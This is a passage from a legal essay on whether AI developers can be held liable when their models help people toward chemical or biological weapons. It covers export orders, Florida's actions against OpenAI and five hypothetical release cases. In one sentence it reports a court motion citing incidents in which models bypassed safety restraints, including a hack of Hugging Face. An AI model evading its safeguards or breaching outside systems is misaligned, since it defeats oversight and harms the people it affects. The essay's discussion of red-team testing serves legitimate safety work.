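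The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. That seems doubtful, because the company had never made the weights available outside the company and offered Mythos only to selected customers. The legal basis for the order was strongest for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since the essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein points out that these employees may have included the people Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

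In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House thought a new law was necessary to cover remote use. Lawyers sometimes read too much into such bills, since legislators also pass laws to remove doubt about what existing law covers.

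### Answers as technology

Rozenshtein offers a reading of the EAR that avoids the question of whether a user with access to a model has received it. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so a model's answer could itself be technology if it contains such information. The company plainly releases that answer to the user who reads it.

This reading poses a greater risk to developers when applied to biology and chemistry than it did in the June dispute. A detailed answer about producing a listed toxin might meet the definition, and Bloomfield and colleagues think that if a public model gave such an answer to a foreign user, the developer could be responsible for a deemed export. The developer could say that the answer repeated published material, which the rules exclude. But Bloomfield and colleagues note that a model trained only on public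 data can combine it into something that no single source contains.

The reading does not justify the June order very well. The letter required a licence for the models without identifying any kind of answer or any controlled item that the answers would help to develop. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has asked for yet are only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. At most, the government could have argued that Anthropic's filters were too weak to keep controlled information from foreigners, and that a complete ban was the only reliable precaution. The dispute would then have been about how well the filters worked.

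If a model's answers were treated as technology, a prosecutor could base a charge on a specific conversation. But it would be hard to prove that the company acted wilfully when software wrote the answer and no employee saw it. Civil penalties would be easier to impose.

### The lawsuit and the later rules

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that it asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint argued that the order went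 beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It also cited a provision in the separate sanctions laws that forbids the president to use them to block "informational materials".

On 26 June Commerce eased its restrictions, so that listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff no longer needed a licence. Reddie quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on both models on 30 June, after a review. Legion then dropped its case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

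Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, which showed what an export order can do in practice but did not settle whether the law allows it. A company that thinks such an order is illegal must still weigh the risk of prosecution against the consequences of obeying.

Commerce has since extended its controls on remote access, but only for computing power. BIS (2026) announced an interim rule on advanced chips and servers in November. It requires a licence to export chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The licence is for the chips, so the rule still does not treat remote use itself as an export.

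The same rule formally removed the only entry for model weights on the control list. The Biden administration had created the entry in January 2025, and the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the removal to 19 November 2026. Weights that a developer keeps private are still subject to the EAR, so sections 744.4 and 744.6 continue to apply.

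If the government were next concerned about a model helping people with toxins, it would have better provisions to cite than it did in June. Section 744.4 deals directly with chemical and biological weapons and is not limited to a list of countries, though it still requires an export. Section 744.6 does not require an export, and it lets BIS inform an American company that it needs a licence for an activity that "could involve" support for such weapons. That wording would fit an order to stop serving particular suspicious accounts fairly well, but an order to stop serving all foreigners would again be hard to defend, since nearly all of them have nothing to do with weapons.

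### Testing with foreign experts

Export rules that might restrain a dangerous model also make it harder to find out whether a model is dangerous. Before releasing a model, developers hire biologists and security specialists to try to get weapons help from it. Many of the best testers are Canadian, British or from the European Union. If an American tester in California shows a British colleague there an answer containing controlled information, the law may treat this as an export to Britain. Sharing test questions and reports can raise the same problem.

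The EAR's licensing rules are often manageable, because sharing many biological technologies with experts from Australia Group countries requires no licence. For experts from elsewhere, a licence can take a month or more, while companies often try to finish testing in a few weeks. The State Department's rules are stricter and require permission for almost any transfer of controlled information about germs modified for military use, even to a close ally. Both the Commerce and State Departments can issue authorisations that last several years, which helps a company that knows the experts it will need in advance.

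Bloomfield and colleagues say the likely result is delay, tests limited to Americans, or less testing. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to test models for weapons risks without individual licences. The June order caused a similar problem on a larger scale when it cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was evaluating the two models.

Testers also worry about the support rule, because a researcher who persuades a model to explain how to modify a pathogen could wonder whether she has assisted weapons work. She almost certainly has not, since there is no weapons project to assist, but Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS to say so explicitly. They also propose a licence exception for approved testing organisations that screen their staff and keep records the government can inspect. They would not remove the controls altogether, because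 a developer that might be liable for what its public model tells foreigners has a reason to test it before release.

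## Have prosecutors or legislatures targeted the makers of general-purpose tools?

The June 2026 export order stopped a release without accusing anyone of a crime. Florida has gone further against a different developer. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a mass shooting. The case concerns guns and the state's ordinary law on accomplices, so it does not test the biological or chemical weapons statutes. But a weapons case would also raise the question of whether a company can be guilty because its chatbot answered a killer's questions.

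### Florida's criminal investigation

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A year later Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said the accused, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT what gun to use, what ammunition went with it and when campus would be busiest, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

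The Florida attorney general's criminal investigation into OpenAI relies on a theory of aiding and abetting. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits or attempts it (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Uthmeier said in the announcement that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

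That comparison leaves out the mental element. Florida's standard jury instructions require an accomplice to have consciously intended the crime to take place. ChatGPT is not a person, so a prosecutor would have to find that intent in somebody at OpenAI.

The subpoenas suggest that investigators are looking for such a person. Investigators requested OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police. They also requested organisation charts for three dates and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. In September, Uthmeier said he wanted to answer questions about the company's executives, including "What intentionality was there?", according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

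He also said that Ikner's conversations should have triggered a red flag for law enforcement, FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reported. He was alleging a failure to act, which is a much weaker basis for an accomplice charge than a log showing that an employee read the conversations before the shooting.

OpenAI still maintains that ChatGPT merely provided factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). In a private lawsuit over the same attack, it has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument about knowledge is stronger in a criminal case, since a company that knew nothing of a plan can hardly have intended it to succeed.

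Uthmeier said in September that the criminal investigation was continuing and he expected to issue more subpoenas. He also cited a second case, the deaths of two University of South Florida students, in which someone had reportedly asked ChatGPT where to dispose of bodies. As of early December 2026, prosecutors do not appear to have charged OpenAI or any of its staff.

Paris prosecutors are pursuing a different theory. In February 2026 they searched the offices of Elon Musk's social network X in a criminal investigation that includes sexual deepfakes made by its chatbot, Grok. If Grok made the illegal images itself, the prosecutors do not have to show what a user did with its answers, which they would have to show in a weapons case.

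### The civil suits

On 1 June 2026 Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) opens by alleging that, because of the defendants' conduct, mass shooters "have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages". But the state does not have to prove aiding and abetting. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

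These claims are much easier to win than a criminal case. A negligence claim does not require that anyone at OpenAI knew about Ikner, and the standard of proof is lower. A similar suit could follow a weapons scare even if nobody made a weapon. If a company told the public that its filters blocked requests for help with nerve agents, while its staff knew the filters often failed, a state could call the statement deceptive.

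OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with the police (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). In September a federal judge sent the suit back to state court (Mealey's (2026), *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*). Later that month Florida asked for a temporary injunction. The motion relies heavily on incidents in which OpenAI's models bypassed safety restraints, including a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December.

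California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). California is the second large state to sue the company over safety in six months, and both suits are civil.

### Section 230

Online companies facing state charges often rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. For example, a website is normally not liable for a libellous comment that a reader posts, although a newspaper can be liable for a libellous letter it prints.

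Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so it would give a developer no defence to a charge under section 175, 229 or 2339A. But it does block inconsistent state liability. In 2016 a California judge relied on it to dismiss state pimping charges against Backpage's executives, but federal prosecutors charged them in 2018. That year Congress also amended Section 230 to allow some state prosecutions over prostitution and sex trafficking, which suggests that Congress thought the section would otherwise block them.

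OpenAI could try this defence if Florida charged it, but the defence covers only information from "another" provider. The section defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The gunman typed the questions, but OpenAI's model composed the answers. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the protection for this reason. He was probably right, at least where a model writes an answer rather than just quoting a web page. The Court did not decide the point, and no appeals court appears to have settled it since.

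### Roman Storm and Tornado Cash

The closest federal precedent is the prosecution of Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash. The program mixes many people's cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders cannot trace who sent money to whom. Some people use it for ordinary privacy, and hackers have used it to hide stolen money. In August 2023 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions on North Korea, and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. They alleged that the service had laundered more than $1 billion, including hundreds of millions for a North Korean hacking group.

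In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the core program, so by the time of the hacks they could not stop anyone from using it. A developer that has published a model's weights is in the same position. But Storm and his colleagues still ran the website through which most customers reached the program, and prosecutors argued that they could have screened customers there. They also argued that Storm knew about particular thefts while the service was still moving the money. In those respects, his position looks more like that of a developer who hosts a model and controls access to it.

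Storm's lawyers argued that he was being prosecuted for writing code and that the First Amendment protected him. Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected that argument in September 2024 and let the case go to trial. In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two, so prosecutors were free to retry him on those. He asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

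Jurors did not explain their verdict, but the charge they agreed on concerned moving money that the operators knew came from crime, and it did not require Storm to want the thefts to succeed. A prosecutor might therefore expect to do better with an assistance clause than with aiding and abetting. The comparison is limited because moving money is a regulated business with its own criminal statute, and no equivalent statute covers answering questions about chemistry.

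A Dutch court was harsher on another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev. In May 2024 it convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, rejecting the argument that the developers could avoid responsibility because the software ran automatically.

### The Galeotti speech

About two weeks after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, spoke to a cryptocurrency audience in Wyoming. Just Security quotes him as saying that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for what others do with them, and that contributors to open-source projects are not liable unless they specifically intend to help a crime. He also said the department would not approve new charges of the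 kind Storm was convicted on if the software was truly decentralised and the developer did not control users' money.

According to the guide, Galeotti's description of the law as "technology neutral" suggests that federal prosecutors are unlikely to charge AI developers without clear evidence of criminal intent. That is a fair reading, and it should reassure a company that publishes model weights for general use. The speech's implications are less clear for a company that keeps serving a user it knows is making a weapon, because Galeotti was mainly discussing aiding and abetting and conspiracy, not offences such as section 229 that require only knowledge.

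A speech is not law either. A defendant normally cannot enforce the department's policies in court, and a later administration can change them. Crimes under section 175, 229 or 2339A have no time limit for prosecution if they caused death or serious injury or created a foreseeable risk of either, so a developer that relied on the speech in 2025 could face charges under a different attorney general twenty years later. The speech does not bind state prosecutors such as Uthmeier.

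### What legislatures have written

Legislatures have mostly regulated AI developers' precautions rather than changing the criminal law. Florida's proposal and a British offence are the main exceptions among the measures below.

| Measure | What it penalises | Is the target the release, the harm or a failure to report? | Is the penalty criminal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Failing to publish safety documents, report serious incidents or follow the company's own safety framework; misleading statements | Mainly failures to report and disclose | No, a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
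| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Mainly failures to report and disclose | No, a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| European Union, AI Act | Failing to document a general-purpose model or, for the most powerful models, to assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents | Poor precautions and failures to report | No, an administrative fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
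| Florida, proposed in September 2026 | Owning, controlling or distributing an AI product that takes part in a crime | The harm | Yes, including fines and suspension of business in the state |
| United Kingdom, Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool made to produce child abuse images | The tool and its release, even if nobody uses it | Yes, up to five years in prison |

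California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the listed causes is a model that gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

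The federal assistance clauses are much broader than SB 53, with no minimum number of victims and no exception for public information. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still violate section 229 by coaching one person on how to poison someone.

SB 53 could also make a criminal case easier to prove. It requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, which could supply the independent duty to act that was missing in *Smith & Wesson*. If a company promised in its framework to block weapons requests and then quietly switched off its filter to save money, a prosecutor could point to the legal duty it had broken. The prosecutor would still have to prove knowledge or intent. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

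The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including mass deaths from chemical or biological weapons. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would also have restricted dangerous releases. Both proposed restrictions relied mainly on civil penalties.

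A defence lawyer might cite this history as evidence that releasing a risky model is not already a crime. It is weak evidence, because state legislators cannot narrow a federal statute and may simply have wanted rules that apply before anyone gets hurt.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American laws by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce serious risks as well as disclose them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers for intentional or negligent breaches. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though that power would work much better against a hosted model than against published weights.

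In Florida, Uthmeier's proposal would make companies liable if they own, control or distribute an AI product that participates in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The proposal targets companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Courts could order them to pay victims, accept a monitor or suspend their activity in the state. Legislators are unlikely to consider it before their regular session begins in March 2027.

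The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier's office did not release the full text of the proposed legislation. The most important missing detail is the mental state the offence requires. If it required none, a developer could be guilty because a poisoner had used its model, even if its safeguards were the best available. That outcome is not certain, because courts usually read some guilty knowledge into a serious offence when a legislature leaves it out. The word "distribute" would seem to cover publishing model weights, but a developer could argue that it lost practical control once people had downloaded them. The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), a bill on companion chatbots, was milder, with civil penalties for knowing or reckless violations.

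The British offence depends on what a tool was made or adapted to do. Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose image model on abuse images commits it, even if they never share the fine-tuned model, but a company that sells the original model does not commit it merely because some customers misuse it. The weapons conventions apply a similar design test to equipment, and a general-purpose model meets neither test.

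Parliament could create an equivalent offence for models adapted to help with weapons. Prosecutors could then charge an extremist who trained a model on poisons without having to prove that anyone had used it, and the offence would not cover ordinary developers. It would probably need an exception for safety testers. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved organisations test whether models could produce child abuse images, because the testers risked breaking the law themselves.

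## How would the statutes apply to five kinds of release?

Until a legislature creates an offence for models adapted to weapons work, prosecutors have to use existing statutes. How well these fit depends on what the developer did and knew. The five hypothetical cases here vary both, and in each one a user tries to make a weapon.

This section assumes that the developer works in the country applying its law, so that jurisdiction is not an issue. No court appears to have ruled on anything similar, so the percentages are rough guesses. They estimate the chance of a conviction if the prosecutor could prove the facts as described, not the chance of a prosecution. A lawyer could reasonably halve or double the mid-range figures.

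### 1. Nobody notices

A company offers hosted access to a general-purpose model with the same kinds of filters and refusals that its competitors use. A man working alone wants to poison his neighbours with a toxin. The filters miss his questions, the model answers some of them, and nobody at the company reads the conversation.

The company has helped him, even if he could have found the answers in a library. But the assistance clause in section 175(a) of the U.S. Code does not cover help to a lone individual. Section 229 would cover the help if he had chosen a chemical, and sections 2339A and 842(p) might cover the help he actually received. All three require a state of mind that nobody at the company had. A prosecutor could only argue that the company knowingly helped "any person" because it knew that its filters sometimes failed and that some users meant harm. The company would answer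 that it had never heard of this man and had paid for safeguards to keep people like him out, and it would have little need for a First Amendment defense.

The prosecutor might also argue that the company knew whatever its model had processed. Just Security describes a civil case that gives this argument slight support, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice about fares from its website's chatbot, although the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. But the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which does not require proof of knowledge. If a criminal court treated a company as knowing whatever its model processed, the company would become a suspect whenever a user told the model about a criminal plan.

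An English case shows how a prosecution is likely to go. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion on the chatbot app Replika in 2021 that he meant to assassinate the Queen, and it replied "That's very wise". Police later arrested him in royal grounds with a crossbow. The judge thought the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for Chail's crime, but did not focus on the liability of the company behind the app.

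Under the Serious Crime Act, the company in the toxin case would have had to believe that the crime would happen and that its model would help. A company that trusted its filters would have believed neither, and it could also show that it had acted reasonably. In Germany, up-to-date safeguards would be a good defence to a charge of gross carelessness. A conviction is very unlikely in any of the three countries. The company's position would be much worse if a moderator had read and understood even one of the conversations.

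### 2. The flagged account

A man is trying to make a chemical weapon to use on a crowd. A moderator reads his conversations, marks the account "probable weapons work" and tells the head of safety, who leaves the account open because the man pays for an expensive plan. The model keeps answering him for another month, until the police arrest him with the precursors he has bought.

Section 229(a)(2) is the natural charge in the United States. The man has already broken the law by buying the precursors for an attack, and each answer since the moderator's report has helped him "in any way". The two sides would argue over the word "probable". Section 229 requires knowledge, and the defence would say that the head of safety only suspected the customer. It would also point to places where Congress chose a lower standard. Section 842(c) of the U.S. Code bars a licensed dealer from distributing explosives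 to somebody he "has reason to believe" will take them to a state that bans them. Section 2339 punishes people who hide a weapons offender if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that he is one.

The prosecutor would reply that the jury should look at what the moderator and her boss read, not at her label, "probable weapons work". If the man had described the attack, anyone who read the description knew what he wanted. If he had only asked a suspicious number of questions about toxic chemicals, the label might fairly summarize what anyone could know, and leaving the account open might be no more than reckless. An order not to look at the account again would turn that recklessness into wilful blindness. Staff who use such a label have usually seen more than an interest in chemistry, so a conviction seems somewhat more likely than not.

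Section 842(p) would also fit if the man had revealed his plan. Section 2339A covers the continued service and also applies to anyone who "conceals or disguises the nature" of support, so a manager who relabelled the account "academic research" could be charged for that. Both sections require knowledge. Aiding and abetting is a weaker charge, because the company gave him the same service as everyone else and did not want him to succeed. The First Amendment would not help the company much, since it could have refused this one man.

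The court must also order anyone convicted under section 229 to repay what the government spent on seizing, storing and destroying the materials. Under section 229A of the U.S. Code, everyone who owes this money is liable for the full amount, so the company would probably pay the poisoner's share as well as its own.

An English prosecutor would have an easier time. The head of safety believed that the man would go on making the chemical with the model's help, and she was at least reckless about his purpose. It would not matter that he started before anybody read his messages, because section 47 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* treats continuing an act as doing it. She is probably senior enough for the company to be guilty too. The defence of acting reasonably looks hopeless if the account was left open for money. It would look much stronger if detectives had asked her to leave it open while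 they watched him, because the court has to consider any authority she claims to have had.

A German prosecutor would charge her personally. If she saw the danger and accepted it, she intentionally promoted the weapon. If she persuaded herself that the man was harmless, a court could still find her grossly careless.

The fact that matters most in the American case is whether the man had told the model what the chemical was for.

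### 3. Published weights

A company tests a new model before release. Novices who use it do far better on weapons-related tasks than novices without it, and the engineers report that users could easily remove the safeguards. The chief executive reads both findings and publishes the weights anyway. Months later, a man unknown to the company downloads them, removes the safeguards and tries to make a chemical weapon.

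Many people would blame this company more than the one whose filters failed. It knew that the model was dangerous, that the safeguards would not last and that it could never recall the copies, but it did not know about the man.

The prosecutor would have to rely on statistics. If one downloader in a million would try to make a weapon, and five million people download the weights, the chance that at least one will try is more than 99 per cent. A company that expects that many downloads would then be practically certain that it is helping somebody, and section 229 forbids helping "any person".

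The defence could point out that, on the same figures, the chance that any particular downloader is a weapon-maker is still one in a million, and that the company has no reason to suspect one more than another. If near certainty that some downloader is a weapon-maker counted as knowledge, guilt would depend on the number of downloads. With 10,000 downloads, the same model would have about a 1 per cent chance of reaching a weapon-maker, so a lawful release could become a crime because more students downloaded the model. The one-in-a-million figure is also invented. Nobody knows the real one, which makes it hard to prove that the company was nearly certain a weapon-maker would download the model.

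The other American offences fit worse. Section 175(a) would not cover helping a lone man, even if he had chosen a toxin. Under section 2339A, the company would have to know or intend that its support was "to be used" for the crime, and section 842(p) requires either criminal intent or knowledge of a particular recipient's plans. The company's free speech argument is also strongest here. A federal conviction seems very unlikely, with perhaps a one in twenty chance. If the man had killed people, a state prosecutor might have a slightly better chance with a charge of reckless homicide.

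The wording of the English offence fits better, since section 45 does not mention a particular offender. Believing that the crime will happen if certain conditions are met is also enough. An email in which the chief executive wrote that somebody would do this "if they can get the ingredients" could therefore show the necessary belief. Without such an email, he could say that these attempts are so rare that he did not expect one. He could also argue that publishing was reasonable because the model had great benefits or because similar models were already available, though the test results would make this harder.

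A European company might have another protection. Under section 54 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, prosecutors may not bring these charges against an online service provider established in the European Economic Area unless prosecution is necessary and proportionate, and the service harms public policy or seriously threatens to. A Paris company, unlike a Californian one, could rely on this if a download page counts as such a service.

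The company's managers face the greatest risk of conviction in Germany, though a conviction is still less likely than not. Under section 20 of the War Weapons Control Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2024), a person who makes a weapon can be guilty through ordinary negligence, but a person who only promotes one must have been at least grossly careless. A chief executive who misread an ambiguous test result would probably be safe, but one who ignored a clear warning might not be. The defence would argue that society accepts the risks of useful general-purpose products, and that the weapon maker's own work came between the release and the weapon. A weaker argument would rest on the verb "fördern". iuscomp's *War Weapons Control Act*, an unofficial English translation, renders it as "encourage", which hardly describes a company whose terms forbid weapons work, but the German word also covers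 practical help.

This is the hardest of the five cases because the company knows that its help is dangerous but not whom it helps, and statutes on assistance mostly assume that a helper has met the person he is helping. Either verdict would also be hard to confine to one company. A conviction based on statistics could threaten authors, software publishers and anyone else who knows that a few of their many customers are dangerous. An acquittal would let a company publish a model it knew to be very dangerous without committing a federal weapons offence, as long as it did not know who would misuse it.

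The American case could be different if the man had written to the company before the release, explained what he wanted to make and asked when the weights would be available, and the chief executive had read his letter. By publishing the weights, the company would then have knowingly helped a particular person. Even so, a judge might hesitate, because otherwise anyone could make a release illegal by telling the developer about such a plan. The company would be in a much worse position if it had sent him the file directly.

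### 4. A model for a violent group

Two programmers download an open model, train it further on weapons material and offer it to a violent extremist group whose aims they share. The group accepts, and one of its members uses the model to try to make a toxin.

Nearly all the American statutes apply. A group with members and a leader is an "organization", so the assistance clause in section 175(a) covers helping it. The programmers can't argue that the model is general-purpose, because they adapted it to teach a particular skill, which is what "training" means in section 2339A. If they wanted the group to attack somebody, they also violated the first branch of section 842(p). Their best defense is that they supported the group's politics and knew nothing about a toxin, but a jury would want to know why they had trained the model on weapons material.

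If the group is on the government's list of foreign terrorist organisations, that answer would not be a defence to a charge under section 2339B. The prosecutor would have to prove only that they knowingly gave the group support and knew that it was on the list or had engaged in terrorism. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if somebody dies. According to *Terrorist Material Support* (Doyle, 2023), sections 2339A and 2339B are among the most frequently prosecuted federal anti-terrorism laws. Both sections also punish attempts, so the programmers might be guilty even if the group had turned them down. For a purely domestic group, the prosecutor would have to use section 2339A and prove that the programmers knew or intended that the model would be used for a listed crime.

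A free speech defence would almost certainly fail, because the programmers were privately equipping a group they wanted to succeed. Their defence would be weaker than that of Paladin Press, which sold its manual to the public.

In England, the programmers' intent to help would fit the Serious Crime Act offence that is simplest to prove. If they had worked so closely with the group that the jury was sure they had either made the toxin or helped to make it, but not which, section 56 would allow a conviction for helping. In Germany, they would face at least two years in prison for intentional promotion, unless the court thought the case less serious. Talking the group into making the toxin would be a separate way of committing the offence.

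The company that published the original model would not be liable merely because the programmers adapted it. It knew nothing about them, and its own model was general-purpose.

The programmers' belief about their customer could change the result. If the group had posed as an approved safety-testing laboratory and the programmers had honestly believed it, they would have had neither the knowledge nor the intent that the American and English offences require. A German prosecutor could still ask how carefully they had checked the group's identity.

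### 5. A foreign state's laboratory

A foreign government's laboratory offers to pay a company to adapt a model to its research on dangerous germs. The company's compliance officer warns in writing that the laboratory may be developing weapons. The managers discuss the warning, decide that it is probably unfounded and sign the contract. Two years later a scientist defects and reveals that the laboratory used the model to try to make a biological weapon.

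Section 175(a) expressly covers help to "a foreign state", and the company did much more than sell a standard subscription. The prosecutor would argue that it received a written warning, adapted its product to this customer's work and asked no further questions because the contract was valuable. That is a good argument for recklessness, but the statute requires knowledge. The managers could also point out that the biological convention allows research on protection against these weapons. A laboratory that studies vaccines may handle the same germs as one that makes weapons, so the managers' suspicion could easily have been wrong. Failing to ask is not, by itself, a deliberate step to avoid the truth. A conviction is possible but less likely than not.

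The anti-terrorism provisions that worked well against the two programmers are nearly useless here. Producing a weapon for a government's stockpile is probably not a "crime of violence" under section 842(p). Section 2339A covers only support for a violation of American law, and foreign scientists working at home for their own government have probably not committed one. If the laboratory had been working on chemical weapons, section 229(a)(2) would cover the company's help. The exemptions in section 229(b) would not protect the company, because they mainly concern American agencies and authorised people who hold weapons awaiting destruction.

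A First Amendment defence would be weak, since the company was doing paid, private work for one customer. If the company had sent the adapted model abroad without a licence, an export charge might be the easiest to prove, because the export rules define knowledge more broadly. A criminal export charge would still require wilfulness.

In England, the managers' suspicion would help the prosecutor more. They believed that the laboratory would use the model in its work on germs, and section 47 would let the prosecutor prove recklessness about the purpose of that work. The managers would have to persuade the jury that signing was reasonable despite the warning. Because the weapons work took place abroad, the Attorney General would also have to bring the case or consent to it. Parliament has since added a defence to such charges for acts necessary for the work of the intelligence services. The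 defence might protect a company that had taken the contract because British intelligence wanted a source inside the laboratory.

The German offence fits best because Parliament wrote it with suppliers to foreign weapons programmes in mind. Signing the contract despite the compliance officer's warning could well be grossly careless. The managers would probably invoke section 20(4), which exempts acts that are both suitable and intended for protection against these weapons. They may have intended to help with vaccines while the laboratory intended something else, so a court would have to decide whose intention counted.

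The American case would be much stronger if the managers had ordered a check on the laboratory and then cancelled it because they expected a bad result, which would be wilful blindness.

### The five cases compared

The American column gives the most suitable federal charge. The last column gives the fact that would do most to change the result.

| Case | United States | England | Germany | The fact that would change it |
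|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hosted model, nobody notices | Under 2%; no suitable charge | Under 5% | Under 5% | A moderator had read and understood one conversation: conviction becomes much more likely |
| 2. Flagged account kept open | 60%; section 229 | 80% | 80% | The user had stated his plan in messages that staff read: conviction becomes very likely |
| 3. Weights published despite alarming tests | 5%; section 229 | 15% | 25% | The company knew that a particular weapon-maker was waiting for the file: about even in the United States |
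| 4. Model tuned for a violent group | 95%; section 175(a) or 2339A, or 2339B for a listed group | 95% | 95% | The developers honestly believed that the group was a safety laboratory: acquittal becomes likely, except perhaps in Germany |
| 5. Custom work for a suspected state laboratory | 30%; section 175(a) | 50% | 60% | The managers had cancelled a check because they expected bad news: conviction becomes likely |
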